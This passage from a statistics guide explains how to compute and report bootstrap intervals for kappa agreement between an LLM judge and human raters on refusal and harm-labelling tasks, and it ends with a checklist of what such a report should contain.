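With 500 replies per task, the separate intervals are 0.41 to 0.57 for refusal and 0.53 to 0.67 for harm. They overlap, but the interval for the difference excludes zero, so checking for overlap is not a reliable way to compare tasks.

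The bootstrap should draw related items together, because drawing them separately will usually make the interval too narrow. Narayanan's data contain 16 summaries of each article, so the bootstrap draws whole articles instead of individual summaries. A safety team should likewise draw all rewordings of one request together. Bootstrap samples can also miss rare labels. If a label appears on only three items, about 5% of the samples will contain none of them, and kappa may be undefined. The report should state how often this happened.

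Resampling items also doesn't show how agreement would change with other raters. In the study of facial expressions, kappa for contemplation was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, although raters saw the same videos and used the same form. An interval computed from either city's ratings alone would not have revealed this difference. Resampling items doesn't capture changes in the judge's answers from one run to the next either, but the team can measure those by running the judge several times.

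### What the report must contain

For each task, readers need:

- the full label set, including labels that nobody used, with the action that follows from each label
- the complete agreement table in counts, before any merging, with ties, missing answers and failed judge outputs shown separately
- each rater's base rates, and how the team selected the items
- the exact coefficient and weights, for example "Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights", and any conversion to a model parameter
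- human reference agreement on the same items with the same labels and coefficient, including who the people were, whether they saw each other's answers, and whether the judge faced individuals or their consensus
- a 95% interval for each coefficient and for the difference between tasks, with the number of items and the unit that the bootstrap resampled.

The main result of the worked comparison, with 500 replies per task, could read: "Cohen's kappa between the judge and a person on whether to escalate a reply was 0.60 for the type-of-harm task and 0.49 for the refusal task, a difference of 0.11 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.21). Kappa between two people was 0.80 for type of harm and 0.50 for refusal."
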